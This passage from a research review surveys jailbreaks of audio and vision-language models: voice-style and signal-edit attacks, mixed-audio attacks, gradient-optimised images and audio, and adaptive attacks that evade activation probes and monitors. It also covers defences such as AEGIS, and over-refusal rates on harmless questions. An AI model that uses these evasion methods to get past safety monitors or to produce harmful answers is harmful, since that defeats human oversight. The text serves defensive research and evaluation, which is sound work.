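The best evidence for displacement comes from changes of voice. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* gave Qwen2-Audio the same 95 requests in several styles of synthetic speech, with one attempt each. The model answered 4 of them in a neutral voice, 32 in a fast one and 38 in a panicked one. In a separate exploratory test, the average component of the activations along the refusal direction was +0.42 for neutral speech, −0.18 for fast speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. This shift explains the model's answers better than it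 predicts a harmfulness probe's score, because the harmfulness signal could have stayed the same while the refusal signal changed.

It also isn't clear how general the effect is. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sped up recordings of 2,497 openly harmful questions to 1.5 times their original speed, and the share that Qwen2-Audio answered rose by only 1.1 percentage points, from 16.8%. In the other study, a voice about 1.6 times as fast as the neutral one raised the share by 29 points. That study had a synthetic voice speak faster, while *Jailbreak-AudioBench* sped up finished clips. The questions and judging rules also differed, and any of these differences could help explain the gap.

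Simple signal edits have erratic effects. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the same speed-up raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.3 points in SALMONN-7B and lowered it by 22.9 points in SALMONN-13B. The drop may mean the model no longer understood the question, in which case the signal really was lost. No single edit raised the rate for GPT-4o's audio model by more than 1.7 points. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues at the security company Enkrypt AI, 2025) found that most edits succeeded on under 10% of general harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o. But on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, adding an echo succeeded about 75% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, though GPT-4o already answered 25% of those requests without any edit.

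Mixtures of voices or sounds can also hide harm. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SACRED-Bench, a benchmark built from three kinds of mixture. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 37.3% of clips where harmless speech overlapped a harmful request, 63.9% of conversations paired with an innocent-looking typed question, and 88.6% of clips with harmless speech over sexual, violent or criminal sounds.

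For the overlapping clips and the background sounds, a failure meant Gemini judged the recording harmless, for instance by calling it suitable for a small child. Gemini could make out both voices in 93% of the overlapping clips, so lost words can't explain most of the failures on them. The background sounds are a harder case for a text-trained probe, because they contain no request and a probe trained on typed prompts is unlikely to have learned to respond to them. The conversations resemble the photo of lock picks with "how do I do this?", since the model has to connect the typed question with what the speakers said.

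When Peng and colleagues plotted the last-layer activations of LLaMA-Omni in two dimensions, typed requests formed separate groups for harmful, harmless and jailbreak prompts, but spoken requests all fell into one group. The model answered 9.6% of harmful requests when typed and 58.9% when spoken. However, *OMNIGUARD*'s speech classifier did well using an earlier layer of the same model, so the harmfulness of spoken requests may have been readable there and only seemed to vanish in the last-layer plot.

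### The risk-to-refusal gap

In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models recognise the harm in audio jailbreaks that succeed. They trained a linear probe for every layer of six audio-language models, using the activation at the last prompt token, to distinguish harmful recordings that got unsafe answers from benign recordings that got safe ones.

The team also measured how strongly each layer leaned towards refusal while the model wrote its answer. At each step *t*, they converted the activation at layer ℓ into word probabilities and added up those for tokens that begin a refusal. They then averaged over the *T* steps of the answer:

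R(ℓ) = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_w P(w at layer ℓ, step t), where *w* runs over the refusal openers

In Qwen2-Audio, the probes' AUROC rose through the middle and late layers, while R stayed near zero even at the end. The other five models showed a similar pattern. Liao and colleagues call this the risk-to-refusal gap and conclude that the models detect the risk but that this detection does not lead to a refusal.

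The near-zero refusal tendency adds little to that argument, which therefore depends almost entirely on what the probes detected. The team had selected recordings that got unsafe answers, so few refusals were left. Averaging over the whole answer also dilutes the measure, because a word like "sorry" is likely only at the start. In a 100-token answer, a refusal opener with probability 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards would give an R of 0.01.

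### How AEGIS turns detection into refusal

The defence leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adds two small components. A gate, which is a small neural network, reads the last prompt token's activation at a middle layer that the team chose using the probes. It outputs a risk score between 0 and 1:

g = σ(f(h))

If *g* exceeds a threshold, safety adapters switch on in the later layers. Each adapter consists of two small trained matrices, *A* and *B*, that change the activation:

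h ← h + α g B(A(h))

The system raises the strength α step by step until the output meets a refusal criterion. During training, the gate learns to separate harmful from benign recordings and the adapters learn to produce the right response, with a small penalty for high gate scores.

Because α keeps rising until the model refuses, a request that opens the gate should nearly always be refused. The remaining share of unsafe answers is therefore a fairly good guide to how many harmful requests the gate missed.

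Averaged over all six models and three benchmarks, AEGIS cut unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% when trained on examples from the tested benchmark, and to 2.6% when the team held that benchmark out. The table shows the unsafe rates for four of the models with no defence and with each version of AEGIS.

| Model | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.9 / 0.3 / 0.1% | 16.9 / 0.2 / 7.5% | 17.2 / 0 / 0% |
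| Qwen2-Audio | 12.6 / 1.4 / 0.8% | 16.7 / 0 / 0.8% | 42.5 / 1.6 / 0% |
| Ultravox v0.5 | 7.2 / 0.4 / 4.0% | 4.4 / 0 / 2.4% | 0.4 / 0 / 0% |
| Voxtral Small | 18.9 / 0.6 / 10.3% | 22.8 / 0.6 / 13.2% | 26.4 / 0 / 0.4% |

The average of 2.6% hides much weaker results for Voxtral Small, where more than half of the unsafe answers remained on two held-out benchmarks.

AEGIS also increased over-refusal, raising refusals of spoken versions of XSTest's harmless questions by an average of 6.3 percentage points, or about 7 points in the held-out setting. Gemma 4's refusal rate on these questions roughly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%. The gate limited the increase. Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate rose by 5.3 points with the gate and by 21.9 points with the adapters always on. SARSteer, which has no gate, added 41.6 points in the same comparison.

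These tests cover a narrower range of attacks than the benchmark names suggest. The AJailBench part appears to be the clean base set from *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which consists of text jailbreaks read aloud in 118 synthetic voices. The sped-up, noisy and otherwise edited clips are in a separate set. The JALMBench part varies the voice and language or spells out a sensitive word, and the SACRED-Bench part contains only conversations. AEGIS may therefore have been tested on few or no simple signal edits.

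### Does the model recognise the harm?

The probes and the gate were trained on recordings, so their success isn't direct evidence of how a probe trained on typed prompts would perform. They could also have learned to detect something other than harm. The harmful recordings came from the jailbreak benchmarks, while the team made the benign training recordings separately by converting ordinary prompts and instructions to speech, so the two sets probably differed in voice, length, number of speakers and style of request. Length alone could be a strong clue, since the role-play recordings in the study by Feng and colleagues averaged 25 seconds and the plain harmful ones 6 seconds.

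Models do represent how a clip was made. Cheng and colleagues plotted the audio encoder's output for three models and found that recordings grouped by type of edit more than by meaning. In Qwen2-Audio, though, by layer 8 they grouped mainly by meaning, and by layer 31 the edits were hardly distinguishable. The AEGIS probes improved with depth in the same model. If they had relied mainly on traces of how the clips were made, we'd expect them to do best in the early layers.

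The XSTest results also count against the simplest version of this objection, that the gate treats every unfamiliar voice as dangerous. The XSTest questions were generated with a newer speech program, Qwen3-TTS, and such a gate would have caused far more refusals than this one did. But the questions are short and plain, with one speaker, so a gate that had learned to detect long role-plays or conversations between several people would also pass this test.

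Holding out a benchmark also doesn't show whether the gate detects harm, because the ordinary benign recordings stay the same. A gate that had learned to flag anything unlike the benign training clips could catch a new kind of attack without representing its harm. The middle layers probably carry some information about harm, since Foo and Lee found a strong harmful-versus-harmless direction in plain speech. It is unknown how much of the AEGIS signal reflects harm rather than jailbreak style.

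### The same edits on harmless requests

A better test would also apply each attack to harmless requests, using matched pairs like those for testing text in images. Researchers could record the questions about a neighbour's front door and the speaker's own door in the same voice. They would then make the voice sound panicked in both, put both into the same role-play or conversation, or speed both up by the same amount. They would score every version with a text-trained probe, keeping its original threshold.

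The table uses invented scores to illustrate possible results. The probe in the last row was trained to separate edited harmful clips from unedited benign ones, so it learned to detect the edit instead of harmfulness.

| Case | Harmful, plain | Benign, plain | Harmful, edited | Benign, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probe, signal kept | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Text probe, signal displaced by an offset | 4 | −4 | −1 | −9 |
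| Text probe, signal lost or along another direction | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio probe that detects the edit | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |

AEGIS compares attacks (the "harmful, edited" column) with ordinary benign speech (the "benign, plain" column). A probe that detects harm and one that detects only the edit get identical scores in these two columns. Their scores differ in the "benign, edited" column, which is missing from this comparison.

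If the text-trained probe gives edited harmful and benign clips the same score, the researchers would need to train a new probe on half of the matched clips and test it on the rest. If the new probe can tell them apart, that would mean the model still represents the harm, but along a different direction. If it can't, asking the model to transcribe the clips would show whether it had recognised the words. If the model gives a harmful answer to a clip that the text-trained probe does flag, that would show that the model recognised the harm but didn't act on it.

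Much of the material already exists. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of their harmful requests as a harmless one, and voiced both sets with Google's text-to-speech. Applying their edits to the harmless recordings would take little work. It would also measure false alarms that matter in practice, because someone locked out of their own home may well sound panicked.

### Transcribing the recording first

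If a system transcribes the recording and runs the text-trained probe on the transcript, changes of voice and simple signal edits should have little effect. Feng and colleagues checked 160 recordings with edits such as noise, echo and altered pitch, and Whisper got only 1.9% of the words wrong on average, so a probe would receive almost the same text as for a plain recording. The main experiment excluded clips with more than a quarter of the words wrong, so harsher edits could cause more transcription errors. They would also make the request harder for the guarded model to understand.

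*AEGIS* includes a related comparison on Qwen2-Audio, in which Whisper preprocesses the audio before the model answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Benchmark | No defence | Whisper first | AEGIS, benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJailBench | 12.6% | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| JALMBench | 16.7% | 31.1% | 0.8% |
| SACRED-Bench conversations | 42.5% | 3.2% | 0% |

Transcribing the audio with Whisper made almost no difference on AJailBench, as we'd expect if those attacks work through their wording, but it nearly eliminated unsafe answers to the conversations. Once the words arrived as text, they were evidently enough for the text model's safety training to work, which suggests that the harm signal from speech had been displaced, weakened or ignored. Over-refusal rose by only 1.4 points.

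Whisper may have raised the unsafe rate on JALMBench by making foreign speech and spelled-out words easier for the model to understand. That would fit Peng and colleagues' finding that attacks in other languages succeeded less often, on average, than English ones. But three other defences, including a system prompt about safety, also raised the unsafe rate, to between 22.7% and 27.0%. The undefended figure may therefore come from an easier sample, or the rates may vary a lot between runs.

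None of this tests a probe on the transcripts, because Whisper only transcribed the audio and any refusal still came from the model.

Text classifiers also need to cope with transcription errors. *AudioGuard* (2026) trained one on prompts that had been converted to synthetic speech and then transcribed, so the training text contained realistic mistakes. Average accuracy on two sets of recordings rose from 91.7% to 94.8%. Developers could train a text probe the same way without collecting recordings from users.

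As with images, a transcript keeps only the words, so the transcript of a harmless lecture played over violent sounds would contain only the lecture. *AudioGuard* handles such cases with a separate sound classifier, which did much better than audio-language models asked to judge the clips. SALMONN-Guard, the defence by Yang and colleagues, processes speech, background sound and the typed question together. It missed 5.2% of the harmful background sounds and flagged none of 400 harmless clips, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 88.6% of the harmful sounds. However, SALMONN-Guard was trained on the same kinds of mixture, and the training changed its audio encoder, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary encoder preserves the information needed to detect these sounds.

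When the audio is a conversation, the probe has to be run on the transcript and the typed question together, because a question like "How would I do what they just described?" seems harmless without the transcript, which shows that the speakers were discussing a neighbour's lock.

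## Optimised images and audio against a model guarded by a probe

An attacker with a copy of the model can tailor an image or recording to that model, rather than make a generic change such as speeding up the audio. To do this, the attacker uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel or sound sample would raise or lower an output. The result may look or sound almost the same as the original. A user might attach such an image to a typed request about opening a neighbour's front door, hoping that the model will answer and the probe won't flag the request. Most published attacks with optimised images or audio are designed only to make the model answer, so their results are little evidence of how well a probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

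### How far small changes can move a score

Attackers can change all the pixels in an image or samples in a recording at once, by tiny amounts, whereas in text they have to swap whole tokens, and each swap makes a large change to the model's input. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that the number of possible 20-token strings has about 100 digits, while the number of possible 512-by-512 colour images has about 2 million digits.

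A short calculation shows why this matters for a probe. Let *gᵢ* be the gradient of the probe's score with respect to input value *i*, and δᵢ the change in that value. For small changes,

Δs ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ

If no value changes by more than ε, the score can move by at most

|Δs| ≤ ε Σ |gᵢ|

It moves that far only if every change pushes the score the same way. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is only

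ε √(Σ gᵢ²)

A 336-by-336 colour image has 338,688 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness in an ordinary image file is 1/255. Suppose also that every gradient has a size of 0.001, which is an invented figure.

| Change per value | Largest possible change in score | Typical change from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.3 | 0.002 |
| 4/255 | 5.3 | 0.009 |
| 8/255 | 10.6 | 0.018 |

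If a harmful request scores 4 and the threshold is zero, changing each value in the image by slightly more than three brightness steps could hide the request from the probe. Random noise of the same size would hardly affect the score. The largest possible change in the score grows with the number of values, while the change from random noise grows with the square root of that number, so for this image the largest change is 582 times the random one. For a four-second recording with 16,000 samples per second, the factor would be 253. Both factors are smaller in practice because real gradients vary in size.

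The formula assumes the model is linear near the original image, so it becomes less reliable as the changes to the image get larger. Developers can calculate Σ|gᵢ| for their own probe on ordinary images to estimate roughly how fragile it is.

### Random and optimised noise in speech

Speech models' behaviour shows the same contrast. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) converted 246 harmful questions to speech in three synthetic voices and played them to Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. No attacks succeeded with clean recordings or with random noise added. With optimised noise, 79.47% succeeded on Qwen2-Audio and 91.69% on LLaMA-Omni.

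The zeros may overstate how safe the models were to begin with, because the team counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained a phrase such as "Sure" or "Here is" and no refusal phrase. Peng and colleagues, and Foo and Lee, found LLaMA-Omni much less safe in tests with plain speech. Phrase matching can also count failed attacks as successes. In one of the team's examples of a jailbreak, Qwen2-Audio agrees to write a book promoting drugs but then summarises *The Great Gatsby*.

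Optimised noise can also interfere with transcription. Whisper got 6 to 17% of the words wrong in the optimised recordings, depending on the topic, and sensitive words were disproportionately affected. In one transcript, "bomb" became "van". A text-trained probe given that transcript would receive a harmless-looking request, although the model might still have recognised the original one.

### Patching the activations

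Djanibekov and colleagues tried to repair the activations without retraining the model. Their best defence works as follows:

1. Process the noisy recording and a clean version of it.
2. Find the neurons whose activations differ most between the two.
3. Replace those activations with the ones from the clean version, and let the model answer.

The table gives results for Qwen2-Audio. The last column is the share of words the model got wrong when transcribing clear, harmless speech.

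| Defence | Attacks stopped | Chat quality, out of 10 | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
| Random noise, lowest level | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% |
| Denoising | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the audio encoder | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% |

Patching the language model preserved chat quality best, but simple denoising stopped more attacks. Patching also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers used the clean original recordings when they counted the attacks it stopped. A company that receives a noisy recording doesn't have the original, so it would have to use a denoised copy. The researchers used denoised copies only when they measured chat quality, so they don't report how many attacks the deployable version would stop. That version would also take three times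 the usual computation, plus the denoising.

The team had also optimised all the recordings against the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the denoiser might find noise that it doesn't remove.

A system that only needs to detect harm could skip the patching and run the probe on the denoised copy, as it could with ShiftDC's captions.

### What the model appears to hear

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) looked for meaning in optimised audio in *I am bad*. They altered five ordinary recordings so that SALMONN-7B would give toxic answers to typed prompts it normally refused. Throughout the optimisation, they transcribed each recording with Whisper, whose encoder SALMONN also uses.

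When the researchers set no limit on the changes to the recordings, hostile words appeared in the transcripts. "What is the highest mountain in the world?" became "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world". A music clip produced a transcript in which a speaker calls himself a bigot. People heard only noise, but a sound classifier that SALMONN also uses increasingly labelled the recordings as speech. If the language model receives something similar, a text-trained probe might detect the hostile tone.

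When the changes were too small to hear, the transcripts of the recordings stayed correct and harmless, but the attacks succeeded 7 to 40% of the time. The transcript therefore doesn't reliably reveal an optimised recording.

In most of these tests, though, the harmful request was in the typed prompt, and the audio only made the model more willing to answer. A text-trained probe could score the typed prompt by itself, so the audio couldn't affect the score. This wouldn't work for every attack. One optimised audio snippet produced highly toxic answers to 14 of 24 harmless prompts, so neither the prompt nor a transcript would have given a probe much to detect.

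Unoptimised random noise also worked 8% of the time, so SALMONN seems to have been easy to confuse. Other speech models may respond to different features.

### Do optimised images transfer between models?

Most attackers don't have a copy of the model a company runs, so they would have to optimise an image on a public model and hope it also works on the company's. This rarely succeeded in 2024, when Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 vision-language models, looking for single images that would make a model answer many harmful requests. The images always worked on the models they were optimised on, but had little or no effect on others, even when two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Optimising against eight models at once didn't help the images transfer.

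The exceptions were closely related models. When models started from identical weights and some had extra training data, an image optimised on one raised the harmfulness scores of the others from about 15% to 40–60%. The score on the attacked model was 87.5%. Images optimised on eight very similar models worked almost perfectly on a ninth. A company that lightly fine-tunes a public model may therefore be more exposed to these attacks than one that trains its own.

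Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, suggest that an optimised image acts like a direct change to a model's internal activations, and that different models arrange those activations differently. Suppose a change δ raises an output w·h in one model by w·δ. If a second model does the same job with its activations rotated by a matrix *Q*, the same δ raises its output by

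w·(Qδ)

With a random rotation and *H* dimensions, the average size of the effect, as a fraction of the largest possible effect on the original model, is about

√(2 / πH)

For 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. Typed jailbreaks can avoid this problem because every model converts the words into its own activations.

The researchers argue that optimised images fail to transfer between these models because the projectors differ too much. They found no two models with similar image representations just after the projector. Attacks did transfer when they optimised changes at that point, using only the language model. The fact that each model converts pixels into its own activations may not explain the failure by itself, since ordinary image classifiers do the same and optimised images transfer between them.

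More recent attacks transfer much better. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) optimised images on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on four other models. It compared its attack with FORCE, another optimised-image method, on the two open models and with FigStep on the two commercial ones.

| Target | Comparison attack | *Jailbreak Connectivity* |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.1% | 70.0% |
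| Gemma-3-12B | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 17.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.7% | 47.1% |

The method also learned from how each target had responded to earlier attacks, so these results don't show transfer to wholly unknown models. Most of the images were made for one request each, which is easier than what Schaeffer and colleagues attempted. But a single image made for many requests worked on 34 of 40 new requests in Qwen3-VL-8B and 22 of 40 in InternVL3.5-8B. The averages include legal and financial advice, which many companies would allow. For illegal activity, the rates were 20.6% on GPT-5.6 and 29.9% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

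Images optimised for other purposes can also transfer. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (January 2026) reports that its small image changes steered several commercial models towards a chosen output. *Dressed in Authority* (November 2026) still describes attacks based on small pixel changes as often transferring poorly, but it is reviewing earlier work. It no longer seems safe to assume from the 2024 result that a private model is protected.

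None of these studies tested whether an image that evades a probe on one model also evades a probe on another. Such an image might get the second model to answer but still score high on that model's probe.

### When the attacker also targets the probe

Detectors can score very well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that its detector reached an AUROC of 1.0000 on LLaVA for two kinds of optimised image. An adapted version of GradSafe, an older detector, scored 0.768 on one kind and 0.056 on the other, which means it ranked nearly all of the second kind as safer than harmless inputs. The images were optimised to change the model's answers, with nothing in the attack to discourage obvious traces in the activations, so they may have left some.

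Adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, can often evade an activation monitor if the attacker has gradient access to both the monitor and the model. The best evidence comes from typed prompts. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it falsely flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, then attacked the model and detector together. One detector, HiddenDetect, caught almost none of these attacks, although it had caught 83% of similar attacks not designed to evade it.

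| Detector | Attacks answered, Llama-2 | Attacks detected, Llama-2 | Attacks answered, Vicuna | Attacks detected, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 90% | 0% |
| HSF, a small classifier on the last layer | 67% | 28% | 90% | 0% |
| SaP, several linear boundaries at one layer | 62% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| MTK, the team's own detector | 72% | 76% | 88% | 85% |

At every layer, MTK compares a prompt with stored examples and records where the harmless ones rank among its nearest neighbours. It then flags prompts whose ranks form an unusual pattern across the layers. MTK held up much better than the other detectors, but the team that built it also designed the attack on it, and someone else might find a stronger attack.

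Some attacks can evade a probe without using gradients. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that reads the first few tokens of a model's answer. On Llama, the probe caught every attack of two simpler kinds, but only 65% of adaptive attacks, which were typed prompts selected for their low probe scores. 30% of these adaptive attacks succeeded. On Mistral, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

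These results are for text. Attackers have more freedom to optimise continuous inputs, so there is little reason to expect the same detectors to do better on images or audio.

### Which defences might help?

**Adversarial training.** Developers could train the probe on optimised inputs so that it learns to flag them. Whether this helps depends on how far a request scores above the threshold compared with how sensitive the score is. By the earlier approximation, the smallest change per value that could hide a request is

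ε = (s − τ) / Σ |gᵢ|

If training halves the sum of the gradients but also halves the distance from the threshold, the attacker still needs the same size of change. A linear probe uses only one direction, so reducing its sensitivity may also make it worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. The attacker can also optimise again after the probe changes.

In Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues got the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%, with a probe that used every layer. Probes that used fewer layers had higher rates. But an attacker can adjust hundreds of thousands of values in an image, which leaves plenty of freedom even against a probe that uses a few dozen layers. SaP combined several boundaries and still detected nothing. MTK's better results suggest that how a detector combines layers may matter more than how many it uses.

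**Input randomisation.** A system can add noise to an image or recording, or resize or crop an image, before the model processes it. Random noise stopped 97.6% of the attacks on Qwen2-Audio, but it also nearly tripled the share of words the model got wrong. If the score changed in a straight line, noise would barely undo an optimised change, for the same reason that it barely moves an ordinary score, so real models must be more complicated. *Jailbreak Connectivity* reports that its images still worked after resizing, compression, cropping and blurring. Gupta and colleagues found that playing audio attacks aloud and re-recording them on a phone weakened them more than any other treatment they tried, but many still worked.

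A separate classifier that reads only the written answer never receives the optimised image or recording, so the attacker can influence it only through the answer's wording. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining their probe with a small external classifier worked better than a set of external classifiers that used more compute. Adding a separate classifier to the probe seems the most promising of the four defences, because the two checks are less likely to fail for the same reason.

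When the request is typed, it also helps to score the text without the image. If the text comes before the image, the activations at the text positions can't depend on the image, so the gradient of the probe's score there with respect to the image is zero. Applying the probe at the last typed token would protect that score from any optimised image, though it would miss harm that only the image reveals.

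### What an adaptive test should report

For an adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues multiply the attack success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses to estimate how often an attack both gets an answer and escapes detection. This is correct only if success and detection are independent. If 50 of 100 attacks succeed and the detector catches 50, the formula gives 25 successful, undetected attacks, but the real number could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

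In one test in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, the Llama probe stopped every attack that began with a harmless opening passage. It also falsely stopped every harmless prompt with the same kind of opening, so it had detected the opening rather than the harm.

A useful report on a guarded image or audio model would therefore include:

- what the attacker knows about the model, the probe and any other defence, and how many attempts and how much computing the attacker gets
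- the largest change allowed per value, with random noise of the same size as a control
- the threshold, fixed before the attack, and false alarms on ordinary and similarly altered harmless inputs
- the share of attacks that get a harmful answer, the share detected, and a direct count of those that get an answer without detection
- separate results for attacks on the model alone and attacks that also target the probe

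Testing on new datasets doesn't show how a detector performs against an attacker who knows it and looks for inputs where it fails. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested a detector for text and image attacks on varied held-out data, which measures how well it generalises to new inputs. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that its tests can't fully anticipate attacks that manipulate internal representations. Human testers adapt to the system they are attacking, but those in Anthropic's 1,700-hour exercise worked without gradients.

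A search found no adaptive tests on images or audio for OMNIGUARD, VLMGuard, HiddenDetect or AEGIS. It also found none for any harmfulness probe trained only on text.
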